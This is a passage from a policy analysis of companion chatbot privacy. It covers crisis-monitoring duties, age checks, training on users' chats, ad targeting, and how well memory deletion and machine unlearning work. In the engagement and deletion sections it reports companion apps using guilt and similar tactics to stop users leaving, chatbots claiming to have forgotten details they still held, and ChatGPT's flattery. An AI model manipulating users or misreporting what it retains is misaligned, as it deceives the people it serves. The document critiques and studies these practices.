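| Time limit on storage | None | None | Five years for chat logs |
| Copying and deletion | Both | No rule | Both |
| Users in danger | Detect, intervene, alert a contact | Protocol with referral to crisis services | Monthly risk assessments |
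| Age | Identify minors | California adds duties for known minors | Duties if the provider should know |

### How safety duties increase monitoring

Almost everyone would want a companion chatbot to detect when a user says they want to die. To do that, the software has to check every user's messages, including those of people in no danger.

Monitoring messages adds little intrusion by itself, since a language model already processes every message to answer it. The greater intrusion occurs when the provider then stores a label, shows the conversation to an employee or tells someone else.

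False alarms make those steps risky. Suppose a provider checks a million conversations, 1,000 of which involve a real risk of self-harm. Its software catches 90% of these and wrongly flags only 1% of the others. That gives 900 correct warnings and 9,990 false ones, so about eleven in every twelve flagged conversations would involve no real risk. These numbers are invented, but any system that searches for something rare has the same problem. Showing a helpline number to someone who doesn't need it does little harm, but marking their account as high risk for self-harm or phoning a parent could do a lot.

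New York and California impose a basic duty to detect danger and refer the user to help, which a provider can do without keeping a label. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon go further and require escalation for users with repeated or severe signs of crisis. Oregon also requires extra intervention for someone who keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources. This makes clinical sense because a third warning sign in a week is more worrying than a first, but the provider cannot recognise the third unless it has kept a record of the first two.

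China's Measures go further by requiring users to register and supply information such as their age and a guardian or emergency contact. The provider must contact that person if it finds that the user is clearly in a life-threatening situation, such as attempting suicide, or is suffering a major financial loss. Some users of companion chatbots protect themselves by using a false name, which is harder when the provider must be able to reach someone on their behalf. The provider also stores the contact's details, perhaps without the contact's knowledge.

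A user's emergency contact may be the wrong person to alert. Someone who opened an account while married might still have their former husband listed after the divorce. A message meant to save the user's life could reveal to him details of their mental health and the fact that they had been confiding in a chatbot. Emergency contacts can still be worth having, but providers should at least ask users to confirm them regularly, and tell the contact only what is needed to get help.

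The Chinese draft was more intrusive. It required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, and to have a human operator take over when someone explicitly raised suicide. The final Measures drop both requirements. They still require providers to remind users who seem too dependent that they are talking to an AI, so providers need some way to measure dependence. Counting hours of use reveals much less about users than analysing what they say about their loneliness. Providers only need to track time for the separate reminder after every two hours of continuous use.

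The People-First Chatbot Act also has privacy rules that are in tension with its monitoring duties. Providers would have to assess their chatbots every month for risks including emotional dependence. Under the bill, signs of dependence include a user expressing distress at the prospect of losing access or appearing to substitute the chatbot for human relationships. A provider might test for this with simulated users or volunteers, but the easiest method would be to search real conversations for these signs.

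The bill also exempts safety work from its definition of "profiling", without defining safety. A safety team could label someone lonely or unstable, and the ban on using profiling labels for other purposes would not clearly apply to that label. The separate ban on using chat logs for advertisements would still help, but a simpler solution is to restrict labels created for safety work to that purpose.

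### Age checks and parents

Rules for minors create another reason to identify users, because a provider can't find the children without also checking the adults. Tobey and colleagues report that most of the state laws avoid this because their duties begin only once a provider knows, or should know, that a user is a minor. Colorado and Georgia also require providers to make commercially reasonable efforts to estimate users' ages. Georgia requires this only where it is proportionate to the risk that a user could reach features that may generate sexually explicit content.

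The methods differ greatly in what they collect:

| Method | What the provider learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for a date of birth | Whatever the user enters | Children can lie |
| Estimating age from conversations | A guess drawn from private chats | Wrong guesses, and more profiling |
| Checking an identity document or selfie | Often a name, a face and a birth date | A leak can connect a real identity to intimate chats |
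| Receiving an age range from the device or app store | Only the range | Shared devices and false details at setup |

The age range looks like the best compromise. Colorado's legislature passed a separate measure in 2026 that requires app developers to request an age-range signal when a user downloads and opens an app. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Summary of IT and AI Legislation* (2026), developers must rely on the signal unless they have reliable evidence that the user's real age differs. The signal lets adults use a companion chatbot without showing it an identity document, but it may not help with companions that people use through a website.

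Identity documents can leak even when a provider collects them only for age checks. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord reported that a breach at a contractor may have exposed the identity documents of about 70,000 users, which the contractor had used to review appeals about age. A companion chatbot provider could reduce the damage from such a breach by keeping only the result, "over 18", and deleting the document the same day, though users would have to trust that it had done so.

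Once a provider knows that a user is a minor, the law often gives parents information or control. In China, providers may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives. For other companions, guardians must be able to receive safety alerts, see an overview of the child's use and block particular characters. Even if the overview shows only hours and characters, an entry such as "three hours with the breakup counsellor" would reveal something that a 16-year-old had chosen not to share with a parent.

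The draft also let guardians have a minor's past conversations deleted. Geopolitechs objected that a teenager who had confided in the same companion for years could lose the whole history because a parent thought the child was addicted. The final Measures omit this power. In the United States, Mullin (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, raises a related objection to another federal bill in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*.

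A more serious problem is that the People-First Chatbot Act would forbid a provider to process the chats of anyone it knows to be under 18 without a parent's consent, though it could use the user's age to apply its safety policies for minors. A chatbot cannot answer a message without processing it, so a 17-year-old would need a parent's permission to use one. The Act makes no exception for a teenager who wants to ask about abuse by that parent.

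Parents have a strong claim to know when a young child spends hours talking to a companion chatbot, and a life-threatening emergency can justify telling them more. But a teenager who expects their parents to be told everything may stop confiding in the chatbot, and then the safety software won't detect the danger and the parents won't learn of it. Settings that vary with age, with time limits for younger children and alerts only in emergencies for older ones, would address both concerns better than a single rule for everyone under 18.

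### Limiting what safety systems keep

Providers can meet many of these duties without building a permanent file on each user. For a first or mild warning sign, the software could check the message, show a helpline and keep only an anonymous count. That count would be enough for California's annual report, but it would not show whether the software had missed someone. The provider would need to test for that separately, ideally on invented conversations or those of people who had agreed to take part.

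Where the law requires escalation, the provider has to keep some information for longer. It could store safety labels in a separate system closed to the companion's memory, the advertising team and the model trainers. A user's crisis in March would then not come up again in an August conversation about holidays. But this protection depends on the company's internal rules, because the same company controls both systems. Anyone with the chat log could also recreate the label by running the detection software again.

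Deleting safety records quickly protects users from later leaks and misuse. For example, a provider might delete a risk label if 30 days pass without another warning sign. The period is hard to choose, since someone who attempts suicide in January may be in danger again in June. Deletion also destroys evidence that, if a user dies, the family or a regulator may need to show that the company saw the warnings and did nothing. A provider could keep records of serious incidents under tighter access and delete the far more numerous minor alerts.

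Detecting warning signs on the user's own phone would mainly keep the resulting label from the company, because the companion's replies usually come from a server that receives the messages anyway. A program small enough to run on an old phone might also miss more of these signs.

None of these measures removes the conflict between monitoring and deletion, and a law that requires both should specify which duty prevails. The People-First Chatbot Act would give users a right to delete personal data without an express exception for safety records. A user in crisis could erase the record of earlier warnings, which a friend might hope the company had kept. But many users would be more willing to talk honestly if they knew they could delete their data.

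### Free speech and federal pre-emption

In the United States, companies can challenge these laws under the First Amendment. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) says that repeated disclosures during conversations and mandatory reports about users' suicidal statements may be compelled speech. Companies could also argue that a chatbot's replies are protected speech. In an early ruling in a case against Character.AI, a federal court in Florida declined to accept that such replies are automatically protected and let product liability claims about the app's design proceed, according to Han Kun's lawyers. The ruling was on a motion to dismiss, so it does not bind other courts or settle the question.

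Limits on what companies do with stored chats seem easier to defend because they don't restrict what the chatbot says, but they can still be challenged as limits on speech. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down, as a restriction on speech, a Vermont law that stopped pharmacies from selling records of doctors' prescriptions for marketing. The law still allowed many other uses of the same records. The Court suggested that a broader privacy law allowing disclosure only in a few justified circumstances would be a different case.

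A general ban on selling chat logs therefore looks less vulnerable to legal challenge than one aimed only at advertisers. The People-First Chatbot Act contains both, and its advertising clause would probably be harder to defend. The act's supporters could reply that it also restricts training, profiling and storage, and that users confiding in a companion have very different expectations from a doctor writing a prescription.

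Age checks raise a separate free-speech problem because they can deter adults from lawful conversations. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age verification on pornographic websites. Georgia's duty, which is tied to sexually explicit content, fits that precedent better than a requirement to verify all users regardless of what they discuss.

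The other objection is that fifty different state laws would be unworkable, and that Congress should pre-empt them with one national rule. The definitions do vary widely, and a small company might struggle to work out which ones cover its product. The duties vary less, since all twelve states require an AI disclosure and a crisis protocol. A provider can often apply the strictest version everywhere, but that works less well when one state requires safety records to be kept and another requires them to be deleted.

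The Trump administration opposes some state regulation of AI, and a December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, so companies that want a single national rule need Congress to pass one. The order's plan for such a law would exempt state child-safety rules. That exemption could preserve most of what states have enacted for minors, but it would not clearly protect limits on the use of adults' conversations, like those proposed in New Jersey. The People-First Chatbot Act, by contrast, would leave in place any state law that protects users at least as well as the Act does.

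## Using private conversations for training, advertising and engagement

Secondary use is anything a provider does with a message besides answering it. For companion chatbots, this mostly means training models, choosing advertisements and keeping people talking. A few chatbot laws restrict these uses, but in much of the United States providers largely set their own rules.

### How chats become training data

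A company that trains on chats first selects some conversations and may try to remove names and other identifiers. People or software then rate the chatbot's replies, and the company adjusts the model to make replies like the higher-rated ones more likely.

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports from leaked documents that hundreds of contractors in OpenAI's Project Lily programme read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes whole ones, and rate the replies. They do not see usernames. OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information first, but acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review.

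A filter could remove the user's name from the message about antidepressants before one of these contractors read it. But if the filter also removed the medication, the divorce and the insomnia, the contractor couldn't judge the quality of the reply. Details like these can also identify people. Business Insider's reporters identified at least one person from chats that Meta's contractors had reviewed, according to King, Klyman and colleagues in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025).

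### Who trains by default

King and colleagues at Stanford examined 28 policies and help documents from six US developers, mostly the versions in force in May 2025. All six developers appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. Anthropic asked users for permission until September 2025, when it switched to using their chats unless they opted out. Amazon's written policies did not mention the practice, so the researchers relied on a notice in its chatbot.

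The table combines their findings with those of Zhan and colleagues on two dedicated companions, Replika and Nomi, whose policies also allow training on users' content.

| Chatbot | Way to refuse training | How long the provider keeps chats |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | Some indefinitely |
| Claude | Yes | Five years, or 30 days for users who opt out |
| Copilot | Yes | A limited period |
| Gemini | Unclear | 18 months by default, three years if a person has reviewed them |
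| Meta AI | None specified | As long as Meta needs them |
| Amazon Nova | None specified | Some indefinitely |
| Replika | None | Periods that vary by type of data |
| Nomi | None | No period stated, but immediate erasure promised on deletion |

It is unclear whether Gemini users can opt out, because King and colleagues list an opt-out in their table but write elsewhere that Google offers no clear way to do so. The time limits also have exceptions, and all six general developers appear to keep some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks.

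Developers differ on whether they train on teenagers' chats. Microsoft excludes signed-in users under 18 from training, and Google trains on teenagers' chats only if they opt in. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI described no special treatment for teenagers, so they probably trained on these chats by default. Developers typically exclude business customers' conversations unless the customers agree to their use.

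Companion apps often claim broad rights to users' content in their terms of service. Replika's terms require users to grant a "perpetual, irrevocable, and sublicensable" licence to what they write. Grok lets users opt out of training but claims a licence to share their content for "any purpose", which conflicts with its privacy policy. In Europe, a copyright licence does not give a company a legal basis for processing personal data, so Zhan and colleagues' argument that such licences nullify opt-outs goes too far there. The licence could matter a great deal in an American state with no general privacy law.

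### The Scatter Lab case

Scatter Lab, a start-up in Seoul, ran an app called Science of Love. Users uploaded their messages from KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging app, and the app estimated how much the other person liked them. The company then used the messages to build Iruda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, which it released in December 2020.

Scatter Lab developed the chatbot Iruda with about 9.4 billion sentences from some 600,000 users, without removing names, phone numbers or addresses. Its replies came from a database of about 100 million sentences that women in their twenties had written in private chats. Some replies contained what looked like real names and addresses, and the company withdrew Iruda within three weeks.

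Scatter Lab argued that its privacy policy listed the development of new services among its purposes. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission rejected this argument in April 2021, deciding that people who had uploaded messages to learn about a relationship could not have expected the company to build a chatbot from them. The commission also found that Scatter Lab had collected data from children under 14 without their parents' consent. It imposed penalties of 103.3 million won (about $93,000).

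Iruda's developer relaunched the chatbot in 2022 with a new model and more protection for personal details, and later built Zeta, a popular character-chat app. In June 2025, a Seoul court ordered the company to pay 100,000 to 400,000 won (at most about $300) each to some of the users who had sued. The penalties were small, and the compensation took more than four years.

Iruda's worst fault, repeating other people's messages, is less likely today because current models write new sentences instead of retrieving existing ones, although they can still memorise and repeat parts of their training data. The commission's reasoning still applies, because "improving our services", the phrase many providers now rely on, is about as vague as "developing new services". Half of the uploaded messages came from partners and friends who may never have opened the app.

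### Should providers have to ask before training?

The best argument for training on real chats is that it makes chatbots safer, because people in distress write things that testers would not think of. According to Cox, Project Lily's contractors were teaching ChatGPT to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human. Flattery and posing as human are two of the most worrying habits a companion chatbot can have. Microsoft also says that a wider range of conversations helps its chatbot serve more languages and cultures.

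Real chats improve safety only if the company uses them for that purpose, and training on users' feedback can make a model worse. When OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of ChatGPT in 2025, it said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the problem, because people sometimes prefer replies that agree with them.

Developers don't need everyone's chats to train their models. More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, so if only 1% agreed to share their chats for training, the company would have 12 million volunteers. At the same rate, a companion app with 50,000 users would have 500, and might have to pay people to take part.

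Users who choose to share their chats may differ from those who most need protection. Someone in crisis is unlikely to have gone through the settings to opt in. The law could therefore let a provider review a small sample of crisis conversations without the users' consent, provided it removes identifiers, uses the sample only to correct dangerous replies and deletes it afterwards.

Providers should have to ask before any other training on consumers' chats. Under an opt-out, whether someone's chats are used depends mostly on whether they have found the setting, and few of the British users in Grosse and Ebert's survey knew that they could refuse. In a survey cited by PPC Land, 7% of Meta users wanted the company to train AI on their data and 66% opposed it. noyb, which campaigns against the practice, commissioned that survey, but the gap is too wide to blame on the wording alone. King and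 colleagues also recommend an opt-in. Anthropic built leading models while it had one, though its decision to abandon it suggests that the policy had real disadvantages. A complete ban would stop adults who are happy to contribute, and it is hard to see whom it would protect apart from the people mentioned in their chats.

The choice has to come before training, since a provider cannot easily remove a conversation from a model afterwards.

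### How ChatGPT chooses advertisements

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By October, it had extended them to 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. According to Battelle's *OpenAI Plans on Marketing Its Way To Glory. Bonne Chance!* (2026), the company plans to earn more than $100 billion from advertising by 2030.

Advertisers on ChatGPT describe the conversations in which their product might be relevant. Osmundson explains in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) that when someone on the Free or Go plan writes to ChatGPT, a language model uses several turns of the conversation to infer what the person wants, and an auction then selects an ad based on both relevance and the advertisers' bids. If the user has personalised ads switched on, the system can also draw on past chats,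 saved memories and the ads the user has clicked or hidden.

OpenAI says in its help page *Ads in ChatGPT* that advertisers do not receive chats or memories and that ads do not influence the chatbot's answers. It also says it shows no ads to users it identifies as under 18, or near conversations about health, mental health or politics. Users can turn off personalisation, pay for a plan without ads, or use the free plan without ads but with fewer messages and features.

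These limits leave some gaps. The user who wrote about antidepressants should see no ad beside the reply, but could see one three weeks later while planning a weekend trip. OpenAI does not state on that page whether it excludes health memories when choosing the later ad. If a law firm aims an ad at conversations about divorce and links it to a separate web page, the firm can also guess what each person who clicks had been discussing.

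OpenAI also tells users that it selects ads with information that "stays within ChatGPT", which seems inconsistent with its tools for advertisers. For *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts, Phone Number* (Cox, 2026), 404 Media bought two ads and found that advertisers can upload lists of email addresses and phone numbers, which OpenAI matches to accounts. Advertisers can target a list only if it matches at least 25,000 users, so they can't single out one person this way. OpenAI says it usually deletes the uploaded files within 24 hours.

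OpenAI may also receive information from other websites. Advertisers install OpenAI's code on their sites. In an analysis of 1,029 web addresses, Buchodi's *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector* (2026) found that this code sends OpenAI details of the page someone is viewing, along with an identifier that ChatGPT has tied to the person's account. The system appears designed to link this browsing data to the account, but the test could not observe OpenAI's servers doing so, as Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Users Could Be Tracked Across Websites Through OpenAI's New Ad Cookie* (2026) points out.

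Personalised ads in ChatGPT were not available at first in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. Help Net Security's August 2026 report, *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, describes a version in which OpenAI asks users to opt in before ads draw on their activity and conversations, which suggests that the company is able to seek consent first.

### Meta's use of AI conversations

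Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's interactions with its AI features, including chatbot conversations, to personalise content and ads across its platforms. More than a billion people use Meta AI every month. MacRumors (2025) reported that they could opt out only by not using it, although the change did not apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea. At launch, Meta also excluded WhatsApp conversations, according to TechRadar's *Your chats with Meta AI will start affecting what ads you see*.

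Meta says it does not target ads using conversations about topics such as health, religion, politics or sexual orientation. This list resembles the GDPR's special categories, and both leave out emotions and break-ups. Someone who asks Meta AI how to get through a separation could start seeing ads for dating apps on Instagram.

Under Facebook's revised privacy policy, Meta also collects what other people tell its AI about a user, according to *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025). A woman who has never opened the chatbot could therefore be in its records if her sister asked it for advice about her.

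EPIC, the privacy group that helped write the model for the People-First Chatbot Act, asked the Federal Trade Commission to suspend Meta's plan. It argued that an FTC order requires Meta to assess the privacy risks of any new practice like this one. The plan took effect on schedule.

### Advertising and tracking in companion apps

Dedicated companion chatbots have contained advertising technology for years. In 2024, Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, reviewed 11 romantic chatbots, including Replika, Chai and EVA AI. Browning reports that about 90% could share or sell users' data for targeted advertising, and that only one met Mozilla's minimum security standards.

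Mozilla also counted trackers, pieces of code that link what someone does in an app with their activity elsewhere. It found an average of 2,663 in a minute of use, but Romantic AI alone had 24,354. If the average covers all 11 apps, the other ten averaged about 494. That is still a lot, though the count does not show that any chat text left the apps. Surfshark, a security company, examined five companion apps in Apple's App Store and found that they collected an average of nine of 35 possible types of data, with Character.AI collecting the most at 15.

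Companion apps have a strong reason to sell more advertising. Fewer than 5% of their users pay for a subscription, according to research cited in Rijo's *Explaining companion chatbot* (2026). Several advertising companies now place ads inside chatbot conversations, and one, Kontext, raised $10 million in 2025 to do so. The market for these ads is still small. The research firm EMARKETER expected more than 80% of US spending on AI advertising in 2026 to go to ads that run next to AI content, not inside chats.

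### Which advertisements should the law allow?

Providers can fairly say that free services need revenue. If more than 95% of companion users pay nothing, a ban on advertising could force providers to close their free versions, and some of the poorest and loneliest users would lose their companions. OpenAI makes a similar case for ads in ChatGPT, which help pay for its free and cheap plans.

The need to fund free companions is a good argument for showing ads, but a weaker one for basing them on what users confide. A companion could show everyone in a country the same ad for a phone company, as television does. Such ads would probably earn less, and without public figures on how much less, outsiders cannot tell whether they could fund free companions. The law should still ban companions from using chats, memories or inferred traits to choose ads. Even the current message may be a confession,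 so an ad matched to it could easily exploit whatever is troubling the user.

General assistants need a different rule, because much of what people ask them is mundane. Someone who asks which mattress to buy is unlikely to object to an ad for mattresses, so an opt-out seems enough for ads based only on the current question. Ads based on past chats or memory should require an opt-in. When a conversation turns to health or emotional trouble, the provider should show no ads and should not use that conversation for later targeting. Software will misclassify some conversations, which is another reason to require consent before a provider uses past conversations at all.

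A ban on using private conversations for advertising could reduce a provider's ad revenue and make it more dependent on subscriptions. The provider might then have its characters plead with users to upgrade.

### Using what people like to keep them talking

Longer conversations give a provider more text to train on and more places to put ads. Roytburg (2025), in *Meta just tied your private AI chats to its ad business*, quotes an expert who warns that the next step is to design bots that keep people talking. OpenAI says it does not optimise for time spent, but users cannot check this.

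A provider that wanted longer sessions could use simple software to find in its stored records that a user tends to write after midnight and stays longest when talking about their divorce. The software could then send a notification at 12:30 a.m. asking how the user is sleeping, record whether they reply, and try a different subject or time the next night. After a few weeks, the provider would know which worries bring this person back.

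There is little public evidence of how many companies use individual users' records to keep them engaged, but their general methods are better known. Browning describes notifications that urge people to return and open-ended questions that prolong a chat. Researchers at Harvard Business School found that when users said goodbye to six popular companion apps, the chatbot replied with a manipulative tactic in more than a third of cases, such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something. In their experiments, these tactics increased messages after the goodbye by up to 14 times. None of these methods requires a memory of the user, so a rule about stored data would not stop them, although a chatbot that knew why someone felt guilty could presumably use guilt more effectively.

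Longer use may not be harmful in itself. Researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab found that the heaviest ChatGPT users were lonelier and socialised less, but Browning notes that the researchers could not tell whether the chatbot caused the loneliness or lonely people used it more.

Providers can also argue that many users want a companion that messages them first. The woman whose companion looked up the school she had never attended was moved by it. Making unprompted messages opt-in would keep them available to people who want them, and a companion should be free to recall personal details in conversations the user starts. The ban proposed earlier on using sensitive inferences for sales should also cover using a person's distress or loneliness to time messages or to prolong a conversation they are trying to end.

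The same question, such as "How did you sleep?", can be kind or manipulative. A regulator would learn more from the company's internal tests than from the question's wording. The tests show whether the company chose the question because users felt better afterwards or because they stayed for another 20 minutes.

In September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character.AI's developer, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they make money from user engagement, how they process what users type, and how they use or share personal information from conversations. Companies have to answer such orders, which the FTC uses to study an industry and can issue without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. The FTC does not appear to have published any findings by December 2026. Its last comparable study, of social media and video streaming companies, took almost four years. At that pace,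 the chatbot findings would appear in the middle of 2029.

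## Seeing, correcting and deleting what a chatbot remembers

Users who object to these uses can try to remove the information they rely on. Suppose the user who wrote about stopping antidepressants now wants the chatbot to forget it. The main products all have at least one button for this, and often several, but most of the buttons do less than their names suggest.

### What each control leaves behind

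OpenAI says ChatGPT users can read a summary of what it remembers, type a correction, or highlight a passage, such as one about antidepressants, and select "Don't mention this again". That option makes ChatGPT bring up the topic less often, but it deletes nothing. Some replies have a list of sources underneath, showing which chats, memories or files shaped the answer, though it may be incomplete.

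Claude keeps its memory as a list of topics that users can open, edit or delete. It does not store sensitive subjects such as health in memory unless the user turns this on, according to Anthropic's August 2026 announcement *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Most Claude users would therefore have no saved memory of the antidepressants to delete. But the message would still be in the chat log, and on paid plans Claude can search old chats unless the user switches this off, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

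Gemini did not show Jarin and colleagues a list of its memories, so its users mostly have to delete prompts or whole chats. *What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) points out that users may also have to disconnect a connected app if the detail came from it. Replika has a memory page, but it is incomplete.

| Control | What it does | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: delete and turn off memory | Deletes what the summary shows and stops personalisation | Past chats, which can supply new memories if the user turns memory on again |
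| ChatGPT: temporary chat | Creates no memories | Existing memories, which it can use unless the user opts out at the start |
| Claude: pause memory | Stops Claude from using or adding to memory | Every existing memory |
| Claude: reset memory | Permanently deletes all memories | Past chats |
| Claude: incognito chat | Keeps the chat out of history and memory | Earlier chats and memories |
| Gemini: delete a prompt | Removes that message | Later replies that refer to it |
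| Replika: delete chats and memories | Removes them from the user's view | Some details that the chatbot could still repeat 48 hours later |

Temporary chats give the best protection, but users have to choose them before they start typing, when they may not know what they will disclose. Someone might open an app to complain about work and end up describing a breakdown.

Users can also export their data. Anthropic includes all memory data in its exports. ChatGPT users can request an export to confirm which chats are still stored in their account, according to OpenAI's *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT*.

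### Why a memory outlives its chat

ChatGPT's saved memories can outlast the chats they came from because, as OpenAI said when it introduced them, they "aren't linked to specific conversations". Claude also keeps a memory when the user deletes the chat it came from. This can be useful, since a user who clears out old chats may still want the chatbot to know they are vegan. But few people who delete a painful conversation would expect the chatbot to keep a note about it.

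Deleting a saved memory doesn't remove the original message, and by then the information may also have spread through the conversation. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) shows this with three products. ChatGPT repeated a fact immediately after the user asked it to forget it. Copilot said it would not retain a detail, but found it again in the chat history after the user had removed it from the saved memories. In Gemini, the user deleted the messages that mentioned living in Paris, but the remaining replies still revealed the location.

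Ohrimenko argues that deleting a message should also delete every reply that the model wrote with that message in view, every later reply that drew on those replies, and so on. If Dep(m) is the full set of messages to delete along with message m, then:

Dep(m) = {m} ∪ Dep(m′), for every reply m′ that the model wrote with m in view

Suppose message 1 is about the user's antidepressants and message 2 is the chatbot's sympathetic answer. Message 4 suggests a restful holiday because the model had read message 1. Message 6 is a lasagne recipe, which the model wrote without seeing messages 1, 2 or 4. Message 8 gives advice about work and draws on message 4. Deleting message 1 should then also delete messages 2, 4 and 8, but the recipe can stay.

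Most chatbots read the latest exchange before every reply, so each reply depends on the one before it. If deleting a message strictly required deleting every reply that depended on it, deleting the first message would delete everything after it. Ohrimenko's experimental system, DeLLM, avoids this by giving the model only the five most relevant earlier messages. It could delete a lot of information and still answer questions about the rest, but a companion chatbot with the same limit might fail to follow an emotional conversation.

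DeLLM also tracks only what the chatbot wrote, so if the user later mentioned "coming off the tablets", the system would have to find that message by searching for similar text. Ohrimenko's definition of deletion allows a provider to hide a message from the model without erasing it, so an employee or a hacker could still read it.

Background summaries need a different solution, because a summary of a hundred chats draws on all of them. When a user deletes one chat, the provider could discard the summary and write a new one from the remaining chats.

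### One request, eight layers

To delete every record of the antidepressants, a provider would have to erase it from at least eight places. The table mainly follows OpenAI's rules because OpenAI publishes more detail than most providers.

| Layer | Erasure | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Chat log | Delayed | The chat leaves the user's view at once and OpenAI's systems within 30 days, with exceptions |
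| Saved memory | Delayed | The user must delete it separately, and OpenAI may keep a log of it for up to 30 days |
| Summary | Uncertain | Updates take time, and other chats or files can bring the detail back |
| Search index | Uncertain | The embedding should go when the note does, but users cannot check |
| Inferred traits | Uncertain | Users have no button for a conclusion they cannot see |
| Safety labels | Uncertain | The provider may keep them for security or legal reasons |
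| Backups | Delayed | Copies usually last until the provider overwrites them |
| Trained weights | Uncertain | No user control reaches them |

The search index matters because an embedding can reveal the text it was made from. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), John Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of short texts exactly from their embeddings alone. A provider that deleted the note about antidepressants but kept its embedding might still be able to reconstruct the note.

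OpenAI says the 30-day limit does not apply to chats it has already separated from the user's account or must keep for security or legal reasons, such as a court order. Details in a separated chat may still identify the user.

### What chatbots could still repeat

Jarin and colleagues tested deletion by first deleting only the invented users' chats, then deleting the memory too and waiting 48 hours. The table shows how often each chatbot correctly answered a direct question about a personal detail. The first Replika figure is calculated from the average for all five products.

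| Product | Chats deleted, memory kept | Chats and memory deleted |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35% | 27% |
| Replika | about 26% | 13% |
| Copilot | 25% | 24% |
| Gemini | 10% | 0% |
| Claude | 10% | 1% |

Deletion worked well for Gemini and Claude in this test but made little difference to Copilot. In a second test, where the invented users pasted text containing words such as "remember", Copilot's figure fell from 33% to 2%, while Gemini's and Claude's ended at 8% and 5%. It is hard to explain why deletion worked for Copilot in only one of the tests, unless the timing varied.

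Some of the correct answers may have been guesses, since details such as relationship status are much easier to guess than a rare illness. OpenAI allows itself 30 days to delete data, so ChatGPT might have done better a month later. But the details that remained were often very sensitive. ChatGPT could still mention ulcerative colitis and drug use, and in the first test Replika revealed mental-health details about 69% of the time.

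### Removing a conversation from trained weights

A chat changes a model's weights only if the provider later trains on it. A user who deletes the chat before then can therefore keep it out of the model, unless the provider has already made a separate copy for training.

Training spreads a chat's effect across a huge number of the model's weights, so the only sure way to remove it is to train the model again without that chat. No company would do this for every request. Jarin and colleagues quote draft guidance in which the UK's data protection regulator accepts that erasure "may not be possible without retraining the model" or deleting it.

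Researchers in machine unlearning look for ways to remove data from a trained model with less computation than retraining it in full. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues described a method that divides the training data into parts and trains a separate small model on each, so that a deletion requires retraining only one of them. Large language models learn from all their data together, so researchers mostly adjust the finished model until it stops producing the unwanted text.

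Unlearning methods often hide information without removing it. *MUSE* (2024), by Weijia Shi and colleagues, tested eight methods on models that had learned news articles and the Harry Potter books. Most stopped the models from reciting the text to some degree, but all except one severely leaked whether a text had been in the training data. The methods also tended to make the models worse in general and worked poorly when requests came one after another, as deletion requests would. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found that models treated with methods designed to preserve their general abilities retained 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. After compression, a routine step that makes models cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83%.

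Those experiments are two years old and used fairly small models, so the methods may have improved, but Jarin and colleagues described reliable removal as an open challenge in November 2026. A single chat probably leaves little in a model that anyone could extract, but models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated in their training data, and a companion user may describe the same divorce for a year. Providers can at least remove deleted chats from the data for their next model and tell users which existing models were trained on them.

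### How people try to make a chatbot forget

Xu and colleagues asked 146 American users about times when they had wanted a chatbot to forget something, and sorted the 179 incidents into 15 categories. The categories included health, money and sex. They also included loneliness and shame, harsh self-judgement, and conflicts with friends. Anthropic's published list of sensitive topics does not expressly mention these, though they make up much of what people tell companion chatbots. Some users had confided while distressed, drunk or short of sleep.

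The researchers then gave 15 people a chatbot they had built and a fictional version of an incident from each person's life. They asked participants to assume they did not want the chatbot to remember the incident. Only three found the page for managing memories. Seven asked the chatbot to forget, and two deleted the conversation. More might have found a better-designed page. But ordinary users would probably do worse than these participants, who had all wanted a chatbot to forget something before and had just been given a reason to look for the page.

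It is natural to ask a chatbot to forget something, and ChatGPT and Claude both accept such requests for saved memories. But a chatbot can say it has forgotten whether or not anything has changed. When one participant asked a chatbot to forget a phone number and then tested it, the chatbot claimed not to remember. The number was still visible on the screen, and the participant said, "I don't believe it."

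In a second version, called FENCE, people chose in advance which of the 15 categories the chatbot should never remember, and four of the 15 participants selected all of them. Twelve participants found this version's memory easier to understand, and ten trusted it more, though it did not clearly reduce the effort involved.

FENCE would need changes before it suited companion chatbots. When it detects a protected subject, it excludes the whole conversation from memory and, by default, deletes it after 24 hours. Participants objected that a long chat might contain months of unrelated material. In a companion app with one endless conversation, a single sad message could cause the user's entire history to be deleted. The best detection model Xu and colleagues tested caught 94% of the sensitive subjects, but about a third of its labels were wrong.

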